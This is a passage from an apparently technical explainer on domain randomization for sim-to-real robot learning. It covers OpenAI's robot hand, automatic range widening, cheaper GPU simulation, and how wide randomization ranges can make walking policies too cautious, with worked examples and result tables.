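| No randomization at all | 1.1 | 0 |

The added effects, which the simulator lacked, included slack in the tendons, delayed commands, motion-capture markers that briefly disappeared, and small random forces on the block. Leaving them out hurt performance as much as leaving out the randomized masses, friction and other parameters. A smaller time step would not have added tendon slack to the model.

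Each row comes from one training run and ten trials, but the gap is wide. The hand never got past 7 rotations without physics randomization, but did so in six of ten trials with everything switched on. As with other transfer results, the gap does not prove exploitation.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also randomized the time step, lengthening each step by a random amount whose average varied by episode from 0.1 to 0.8 milliseconds. This slightly reduced the compute needed for simulation, but it could not reduce numerical error because the step was never shorter than 8 milliseconds.

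Randomization can raise L as well as N because it can make memory useful to the policy network, and a network with memory usually takes more time per decision to train. In a single simulated world, a network without memory learned the task as quickly as one with memory. With full randomization, the network without memory did worse in simulation, and its median on the real hand was 3.5 rotations.

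When the two defenses are combined, their increases in compute multiply. Also cutting the step from 8 to 1.6 milliseconds would have increased the physics computation by a factor of about 165 instead of 33. An engineer with limited compute therefore has a good reason to apply each defense only where it helps.

### Widening the ranges automatically

OpenAI's robotics team went on to train the hand to solve a Rubik's cube, as described in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Choosing the randomization ranges by hand had meant months of tuning, so the team developed automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges as the policy improves:

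1. Every parameter starts at a single value, calibrated on the real system, so the range has zero width.
2. In some episodes, the program sets one randomly chosen parameter to the upper or lower limit of its range and draws the others as usual.
3. After enough episodes at that limit, the program averages the policy's score there.
4. If the average is above a high threshold, the program moves the limit outward by a fixed amount. If it is below a low threshold, the program moves the limit inward.

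The calibrated start means that the method includes some measuring first, although the team described its calibration of the cube as "very rudimentary".

The team tested the method by returning to the block task and comparing automatic ranges with the fixed ranges of 2018. The first four policies below trained on a quarter of the usual hardware. The three timed policies with automatic ranges are snapshots from a single run.

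| Ranges | Training time | Mean rotations, simulated | Mean rotations, real hand | Median, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, chosen by hand | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Automatic | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Automatic | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, larger run | not reported | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| Automatic, largest run | not reported | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

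For the same training time, automatically widened ranges gave about five times as many rotations on the real hand as manual ranges did. Averaged over the parameters, the ranges in the largest run were at least twice as wide as the manual ones. But the manual ranges were out of date, because the hand and the simulator had both changed since 2018. When the team reran the original 2018 policy, it averaged 4.0 rotations, down from 18.8. Newly tuned manual ranges might have done much better, but tuning them would have taken more labour, so it is fair to conclude that automatic widening replaced engineers' time with compute.

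The team also trained new policies from scratch with the randomization ranges fixed at four widths. Training took longer with wider ranges. Policies trained with gradually widening ranges reached a high score faster than any of the fixed-range policies. Some of the 33-fold increase in compute in the 2018 experiment may therefore have come from exposing the policy to every variation at once.

Training the Rubik's cube policy used 64 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 CPU cores each. Over several months, the policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. This figure includes a good deal of development work, since the team kept changing the simulator, the algorithm and the network during training.

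More training with wider ranges does not reliably help. Zhang and colleagues tested snapshots from other runs with automatic widening. In one run, the average on the real hand was 3.75 rotations after 4.3 days and 3.70 after 5.5 days. In another, it was 3.15 after 5.2 days and 2.55 after 5.8 days. The ranges had widened in both runs. The differences could be chance, but there is no sign that the extra training helped. Their measure of prediction error on real recordings did not improve over those periods either, so an engineer could use it to decide when to stop.

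### Cheaper simulated experience

Much of the compute in 2018 went to simulating on CPUs. Makoviychuk and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's block-turning setup in simulation on a single A100 GPU. Their network without memory reached 20 rotations in a row in about 50 minutes, compared with 30 hours for OpenAI's. Their networks with memory reached about 40 rotations in 3 hours in one version of their paper, and 37 in just under 6 hours in another. OpenAI's network with memory took 17 hours.

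Randomization also seems to add much less compute in these results. A version of the task without it took 35 minutes to reach 20 rotations, so the randomized version took about 1.4 times as long. However, the comparison is loose because the versions also differed in what the policy observed, and the randomized one made a third as many decisions per simulated second. Makoviychuk and colleagues did not run these policies on a real hand, where they might have needed wider randomization ranges and more training to work.

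*DeXtreme* (2022) describes policies that trained entirely in Isaac Gym, on 8 Nvidia A40 GPUs, and then turned a cube in a real robot hand. Training OpenAI's 2019 block-turning policies normally used 32 V100 GPUs and 400 machines with 32 CPU cores each. Training walking robots can take even less compute. Makoviychuk and colleagues trained an ANYmal policy for rough ground in under 20 minutes, with randomized friction, sensor noise and random pushes, and it worked on the real robot.

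The extra compute for stricter settings also matters less when simulation is this fast. If the physics took five times as long to compute, that ANYmal run would take at most 1 hour and 40 minutes.

### Train loosely, then test or fine-tune strictly

An engineer can also train at loose settings and use strict ones only for testing, which adds little compute. Testing a policy for 200 episodes of 20 seconds at 50 decisions per second takes 200,000 decisions. With a 1-millisecond step, that is 4 million engine steps, or 0.5% of the 800 million in the loose training run. A 0.25-millisecond step raises the share to 2%. Running the 1-millisecond test ten times during training would add 5% and could reveal an exploit soon after the policy learns it.

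In *HuMBLE*, researchers at the RAI Institute and Boston Dynamics similarly used two engines. They trained humanoid walking policies in Isaac Lab, then tested how well the policies followed commands and resisted disturbances in a MuJoCo simulation that they describe as high-fidelity and validated against hardware.

Testing only detects a problem, while fine-tuning at strict settings might also correct it with a moderate amount of compute. If the last 10% of the 200 million decisions use a 1-millisecond step and the rest use 5 milliseconds, the run takes 1.12 billion engine steps. That is 1.4 times as many as a run entirely at 5 milliseconds and 28% as many as a run entirely at 1 millisecond.

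Whether 10% is enough depends on how much the policy relied on the error. A policy whose whole gait depends on an artifact has to learn a new gait, which may take much longer than adjusting a few landings.

Fine-tuning also has a technical risk. Reinforcement learning commonly trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and uses those predictions to update the policy. A critic trained under loose physics will predict future reward incorrectly under strict physics. *HuMBLE* faced a similar mismatch when fine-tuning a policy for new commands. It first trained the critic alone for 5,000 rounds while keeping the policy fixed, then used a small learning rate so that the policy kept what it had learned. The same precautions would make sense after a change of solver settings.

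Another option is to run only some of the simulated robots at strict settings throughout training, but this saves little compute. In the earlier example, an exploit that earns 30 at loose settings and 0 at strict ones loses to behavior that earns 10 at both only if more than two thirds of the robots run at strict settings. With steps of 5 milliseconds at loose settings and 1 millisecond at strict ones, the average is then at least 14.7 engine steps per decision, compared with 20 if every robot runs at strict settings, a saving of at most 27%.

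### Switching randomization on late

Automatic widening supports learning the task first and randomizing later, but Hu and colleagues' six-legged robot is a counterexample. Gradually introducing joint friction to an already trained policy made the real robot jitter, while training with varied friction from the start worked. The results may differ because OpenAI's program widened a range only when the policy could already handle the values at its edge.

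Late randomization also favors exploits early in training, because a trick that works in the single training world works every time, and the policy may build its behavior around it before any variation is introduced. Automatic widening may then fail to remove the trick. If the trick stops working above a certain friction value, the policy's score at that limit drops and the program stops moving the limit outward, which keeps training in the worlds where the trick works. A range that stops widening unusually early may therefore be a sign of an exploit, which can be checked with little compute by testing the policy at finer solver settings.

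## When randomization makes policies too cautious

Averaging lets randomization remove unreliable exploits, but it can also remove a fast gait that doesn't rely on simulator errors and would work on the real robot.

Suppose a walking robot can learn two gaits. The fast one earns 10 points on normal floors and 0 on slippery floors, where the robot falls. The slow one earns 7 on both. If a share s of the training worlds has slippery floors, the fast gait averages 10·(1 − s), which is less than 7 once s exceeds 30%. Training then produces the slow gait, even if the real floor is never slippery. In that case, the robot gives up 3 points on every run.

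Widening a range raises s. If the real floor has a friction of 0.8 and the fast gait needs at least 0.5, drawing friction evenly from ranges centred on 0.8 gives:

| Friction range | Share of slippery worlds | Fast gait, average | Slow gait, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 0% | 10 | 7 |
| 0.4 to 1.2 | 12.5% | 8.75 | 7 |
| 0.2 to 1.4 | 25% | 7.5 | 7 |
| 0 to 1.6 | 31% | 6.9 | 7 |

Randomizing many parameters has the same effect, even if each range looks modest. If seven independent parameters each make the fast gait fail in 5% of simulated worlds, at least one of them makes it fail in about 30% of worlds (1 − 0.95⁷).

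A penalty for falling lowers the threshold. If the fast gait earns −20 on a slippery floor instead of 0, training abandons it once 10% of the worlds are slippery. Large penalties made randomization more effective against exploits in the earlier examples, but they also make it more likely to remove legitimate speed. Real policies can choose among many speeds, so the loss of speed is usually more gradual.

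### A robust trot with a lower peak

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, measured this trade-off on the Minitaur, a four-legged robot. They trained it in Bullet to run fast without using much energy, and randomized ten quantities, including mass, inertia, battery voltage, latency and floor friction. To avoid overly cautious gaits, they based the ranges on measurements plus small safety margins.

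They then tested controllers in simulation by varying one quantity at a time over ten values across its range. Controllers trained with randomization performed similarly when the robot's inertia was anywhere from 50% to 150% of its default value. Controllers trained without it reached a higher peak return, but their return could drop sharply when the inertia was wrong. Across all the test worlds, the controllers trained with randomization had returns that were lower on average and varied less.

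Randomized training can produce a lower average in these tests because it maximizes the average over worlds where all ten quantities vary at once. In the tests, nine of the ten kept their default values, so the test worlds were closer to the default robot than most training worlds were.

On the real Minitaur, randomization narrowed the gap between simulated and real returns. The best combination also gave the policy fewer sensor readings. Tan and colleagues ran three controllers trained this way three times each, and all nine runs covered more than 3 metres without a fall in an episode of about 6 seconds. A lower return in simulation can therefore come with better performance on the robot. They still concluded that engineers should randomize only when necessary.

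### Too little randomization can be worse than too much

Cha and colleagues compared three sets of randomization ranges for the humanoid TOCABI before choosing one for their main experiments. The ranges for friction and mass are multiples of their default values.

| Ranges | Friction and link mass | Added joint damping (Nm·s/rad) | Delay | Motor constant | Error in forward speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
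| Narrow | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 1.5 | up to 5 ms | ±10% | 0.345 m/s |
| Tuned | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0 to 2.9 | up to 10 ms | ±20% | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0 to 4.0 | up to 15 ms | ±30% | 0.265 m/s |

Compared with the tuned ranges, the wide ranges raised the error by about a third, which Cha and colleagues attribute to conservative behavior. The narrow ranges raised it by about 70%. Sideways and turning speeds hardly depended on the ranges.

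The narrow ranges probably did worse because the policies trained in Isaac Gym but seem to have been tested in MuJoCo, and a policy that has seen little variation may cope badly with a change of engine. The error for the tuned ranges is identical to the one from the paper's main MuJoCo test with nominal parameters, which suggests that this test also ran in MuJoCo. The results therefore combine the benefit of tolerating a new engine with the harm from caution, so they don't show that 0.6 to 1.4 is the best range for a real robot or for a test in the training engine.

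The size of the errors is also uncertain. In another MuJoCo test with nominal parameters, the policies trained on the tuned ranges averaged 0.42 metres per second at a command of 0.8, a shortfall of 0.38. The root-mean-square error in the first test was 0.201, and this kind of error cannot be smaller than the average shortfall, so the two tests must have differed, perhaps in how quickly the command rose to full speed. The experiment is better evidence that an intermediate width can beat both extremes than it is of how cautious the policies become.

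Perturbing only some of the simulated worlds may partly remedy this. Cha and colleagues applied random state-dependent torques to only half of their simulated robots. In the main MuJoCo test, policies trained this way had a forward-speed error of 0.134 metres per second, compared with 0.201 for policies trained with randomized parameters. In the two-gait example, if half of all worlds are perturbed and half of those are slippery, only 25% of all worlds are slippery and training still favors the fast gait.

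### Feeling the floor before choosing a gait

A policy without memory has to commit to one gait for every floor. A policy that receives a recent history of sensor readings and actions can start fast, detect a slip and slow down. Suppose that finding out the floor is slippery costs c, so the policy earns 10 on normal floors and 7 − c on slippery ones. This beats the slow gait whenever

s < 3 / (3 + c)

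With c = 1, the policy can keep the fast gait for normal floors even if almost 75% of the training worlds are slippery. With c = 7, the robot falls before it can react, and the threshold returns to 30%. Memory therefore helps most when mistakes do little harm and the policy can detect them quickly. The same calculation applied earlier to policies that test whether an exploit works, so memory preserves exploits as well as fast gaits.

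Lee warns that memory alone does not guarantee that a policy infers hidden quantities, because the measurements must reveal them and training must teach the policy to use them. A robot walking on dry floor cannot infer from contact that there is ice two steps ahead. If the simulator draws friction once per episode, a policy may also learn that its first few steps determine the friction for the rest of the walk, but friction on a real pavement can change along the way.

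Under full randomization, OpenAI's robot hand did much better with memory than without it, but memory mostly hurt performance on Valassakis and colleagues' arm. TOCABI's policies also had memory. A recurrent network condensed their past readings into 24 numbers and was trained partly to reconstruct quantities available only in the simulator, such as the body's exact speed. Even with this memory, wide randomization ranges increased the policies' error.

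### Learning from a gait without disturbances

Xiao, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition*, found that four-legged robots trained with randomization earned less reward and walked with their bodies lower, as a precaution against disturbances. Their method, LIT, first learns the gait that randomization would suppress:

1. Train an ideal policy in a simulator with fixed physics and no disturbances.
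2. Train a second network there to predict the robot's next sensor readings, along with the uncertainty of each prediction.
3. Train the final policy with randomization, and give it the ideal policy's suggested action and the predicted next readings as extra inputs.

The final policy can ignore the suggestions. The program also scales the predictions down as their uncertainty grows, because the second network was never trained on heavy loads or hard pushes. When the researchers instead added the ideal action directly to the final policy's output, learning was faster at first but broke down partway through.

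The baseline was the same algorithm without the extra inputs, and it already inferred conditions from recent readings. Over 1,000 simulated trials on each terrain, the average errors were:

| Terrain | Walking velocity, baseline | Walking velocity, LIT | Turning, baseline | Turning, LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth slopes | 0.170 | 0.120 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| Rough slopes | 0.387 | 0.162 | 0.164 | 0.130 |
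| Stairs | 2.371 | 0.992 | 0.515 | 0.552 |

These are squared errors, so the improvement in speed tracking is smaller than the ratios between them. LIT also withstood pushes better. Training included pushes that changed the robot's velocity by up to 1 metre per second. In a test with 2,000 random pushes of up to 3 metres per second, LIT stayed upright in over 300 more than the baseline. On a real Unitree A1, LIT followed a command of 1 metre per second more accurately than the baseline, on average over ten trials, in all five conditions, including a 3-kilogram load and a lawn.

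The gain probably comes from easier learning rather than from a better compromise. LIT's extra inputs are calculated from readings that the baseline policy also receives, so they add no information about the floor. If the robot in the two-gait example cannot detect a slippery floor in time, the slow gait is the best choice above 30%, with or without LIT. But randomization also makes training harder, and a policy may settle on a slow, crouching gait even though a better one exists for the same mixture of worlds. A good gait among the inputs can help training find it. The table compares LIT only with the baseline, not with a policy trained and tested without randomization, so it does not show how much of the lost performance LIT recovers.

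LIT is also vulnerable to simulator exploitation. The ideal policy trains in a single fixed world, where an exploit works every time, and that policy's actions then guide the final policy. Engineers using LIT should run the ideal policy at finer solver settings before training the final one.

### Widening ranges only while the robot keeps up

Another remedy is to start with narrow ranges and widen them as the policy improves. OpenAI's automatic domain randomization does this one parameter at a time, while Rytz, Ly and Havoutis (2025), in *Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies*, used a single width for all the ranges. They wanted one policy to control four-legged robots weighing 12 to 50 kilograms, so they varied the robots' bodies as well as the joint gains.

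Training began with the randomization ranges at 10% of their full width. After each batch of trials, the program measured how often the robots moved as commanded and how often they stood still when the command was zero. It widened the ranges by one percentage point if the first score was above 65% and the second was above 55%, and narrowed them by one point if the first fell below 55% or the second fell below 40%. The program also picked some robots that were challenging but manageable for the policy and generated similar ones.

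In simulation, this usually made the policies more robust than fixed full-width ranges did. On a real ANYmal, it made little difference to accuracy:

| Training ranges | Load | Forward error (m/s) | Sideways error (m/s) | Turning error (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | none | 0.095 | 0.071 | 0.228 |
| Fixed, full width | none | 0.095 | 0.077 | 0.250 |
| Adaptive | 13 kg | 0.104 | 0.070 | 0.292 |
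| Fixed, full width | 13 kg | 0.107 | 0.077 | 0.220 |

With two other methods, which kept the joint gains close to preset values, the robots could stand but not walk properly. This is further evidence that randomizing too little can be worse than randomizing widely, although the researchers tested those policies with different gains on the robot.

The rule for widening the randomization ranges could not have detected much caution. A robot counted as moving correctly if its speed in the commanded direction exceeded 30% of a fixed maximum, or 0.375 metres per second. A robot that moved at 0.4 metres per second when the command was 1 would pass, and the ranges would keep widening. To prevent caution, the rule has to measure the performance the engineer wants to keep, such as the error in speed, and not only whether the robot exceeds a minimum speed.

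### Learning the distribution itself

Engineers can also treat the choice of ranges as an optimization problem. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) proposed learning a distribution that is wide enough to include experience similar to the real robot's but on which the policy still succeeds. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, state a similar goal as

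maximize H(ν) subject to G(θ, ν) ≥ α

Here ν is the distribution of physical parameters, H is its entropy, which grows as the distribution spreads out, and G is the probability that policy θ succeeds in a world drawn from ν. The designer defines success and chooses α, the lowest acceptable success rate. The method, DORAEMON, alternates between training the policy for K episodes and updating the distribution. Each update moves to the most spread-out distribution that is close to the old one and has a success rate of at least α.

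The program needs no extra simulation to predict success under a new distribution, because it can reweight the training episodes:

Ĝ = (1/K) · Σ [ν_new(ξₖ) / ν_old(ξₖ)] · σₖ

where ξₖ is the set of parameters in episode k, and σₖ is 1 if the episode succeeded and 0 if not. Suppose 80 of 100 episodes took place on normal floors and all succeeded, while 10 of the 20 on slippery floors succeeded. The success rate is 90%. If the new distribution doubles the share of slippery floors to 40%, each normal episode has a weight of 0.75 and each slippery one a weight of 2, so the predicted success rate is (80 × 0.75 + 10 × 2)/100, or 80%. With α = 0.85, the program would reject this distribution. Predictions can be too optimistic, so if success later falls below α, the program moves to the nearby distribution with the highest predicted success.

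The requirement also limits training on worlds that no policy could handle. In one of the paper's examples, a cart must hold its position on a frictionless slope of unknown angle. If its motor can push with a force of at most half the cart's weight, the cart can hold on slopes of up to 30 degrees. If the angles are spread evenly from −90 to 90 degrees, even the best policy fails in two thirds of the worlds.

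Whether this prevents caution depends on α and the definition of success. In the two-gait example, with α = 0.8 the distribution stops spreading when 20% of the floors are slippery, and training keeps the fast gait. With α = 0.6, the share of slippery floors can pass 30%, and training starts to switch to the slow gait. If a return of 5 counts as success, the slow gait succeeds everywhere, so the distribution spreads until half the floors are slippery, and the robot stays slow. If success requires a return of 8, the success rate falls as the slow gait takes over, and the program can narrow the distribution while some fast runs still succeed. The success threshold should therefore be higher than the return of the cautious behavior the designer wants to avoid.

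Tiboni and colleagues report that their policies solved standard simulated tasks across a wider range of physics than policies trained with other randomization methods, and that a robot arm pushed a real box whose weight and centre of mass were unknown. These results support using the method to randomize widely, but a policy that succeeds across a wide range of physics can still be slow.

### When a slow gait is the right choice

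A conservative policy gives up performance in likely conditions to stay safe in unlikely ones, which is sometimes what the owner of a robot wants. Let q be the probability that a real floor is slippery and D the extra cost of a fall, in the same units as the return. The fast gait is better only if

q < 3 / (10 + D)

| Extra cost of a fall | The fast gait is better if slippery floors make up less than |
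|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 290 | 1% |

A robot that could injure someone when it falls should walk slowly even if only one floor in fifty is slippery. Conditions can also vary over the life of a single robot. Tan and colleagues randomized battery voltage because it changes with charge, motor strength because motors wear, and friction because carpets differ. A slower policy that keeps working as the battery drains and the motors wear is at least as good as one that performs well only with a full battery and new motors.

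Randomization makes a policy harmfully cautious when the training worlds are worse than the real ones. If 5% of real floors are slippery and a fall carries no extra penalty, the fast gait averages 9.5 and the slow one 7, but training on a mixture with 40% slippery floors still produces the slow gait. When falls are expensive, engineers should penalize them in the reward and keep the mixture realistic. Widening the randomization ranges instead changes the policy's behavior everywhere, even where a fall is unlikely.

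Methods that focus training on the worst worlds make policies even more cautious. If EPOpt trains only on the worst tenth of the sampled worlds and a tenth of the floors are slippery, the fast gait earns 0 in the worlds used for training, so training produces the slow gait. The slow gait suits a machine that must not fall, but it is needlessly slow for a warehouse robot on a clean floor.

### Why stricter solver settings do not cause this caution

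Stricter solver settings make the engine simulate one world more accurately, but they don't add worlds in which the fast gait fails. If the simulated floor has normal friction, s is zero and the fast gait earns 10. But a policy trained this way has learned nothing about slippery floors, so it will probably fall the first time it walks on one.

A policy may still run more slowly after training at stricter solver settings, because a smaller time step can remove energy that the robot was gaining from a numerical error. A policy is too cautious when it runs more slowly than the robot physically could, so losing this extra speed does not by itself make it too cautious.

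Simulator errors can also make a policy slower than necessary. With Bullet's default motor model, Tan and colleagues' Minitaur learned only a slow walk, and the real robot fell immediately. The researchers suspected that the model damped the motors too much. When they modelled the motors and latency more accurately, the policy learned to gallop, at 1.34 metres per second in simulation and 1.18 on the robot. They corrected the model rather than making the solver settings stricter, but the result shows that a more accurate simulation need not make a policy more cautious.

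A randomized policy can score lower because it is too cautious or because it can no longer exploit simulator errors. Engineers can separate the two effects by comparing it with a policy trained without randomization, testing both with the same nominal physics and fine solver settings. Suppose a policy trained without randomization earns 12 at the default solver settings, another trained the same way at finer settings earns 10, and a randomized policy earns 7 when tested at the finer settings. The drop from 12 to 10 probably reflects simulator error, and the drop from 10 to 7 is due to randomization. If training the randomized policy longer on the same ranges raises its score towards 10, part of the second drop came from unfinished training. If it doesn't, engineers can narrow the ranges, give the policy a longer history as input, or accept the slower gait.
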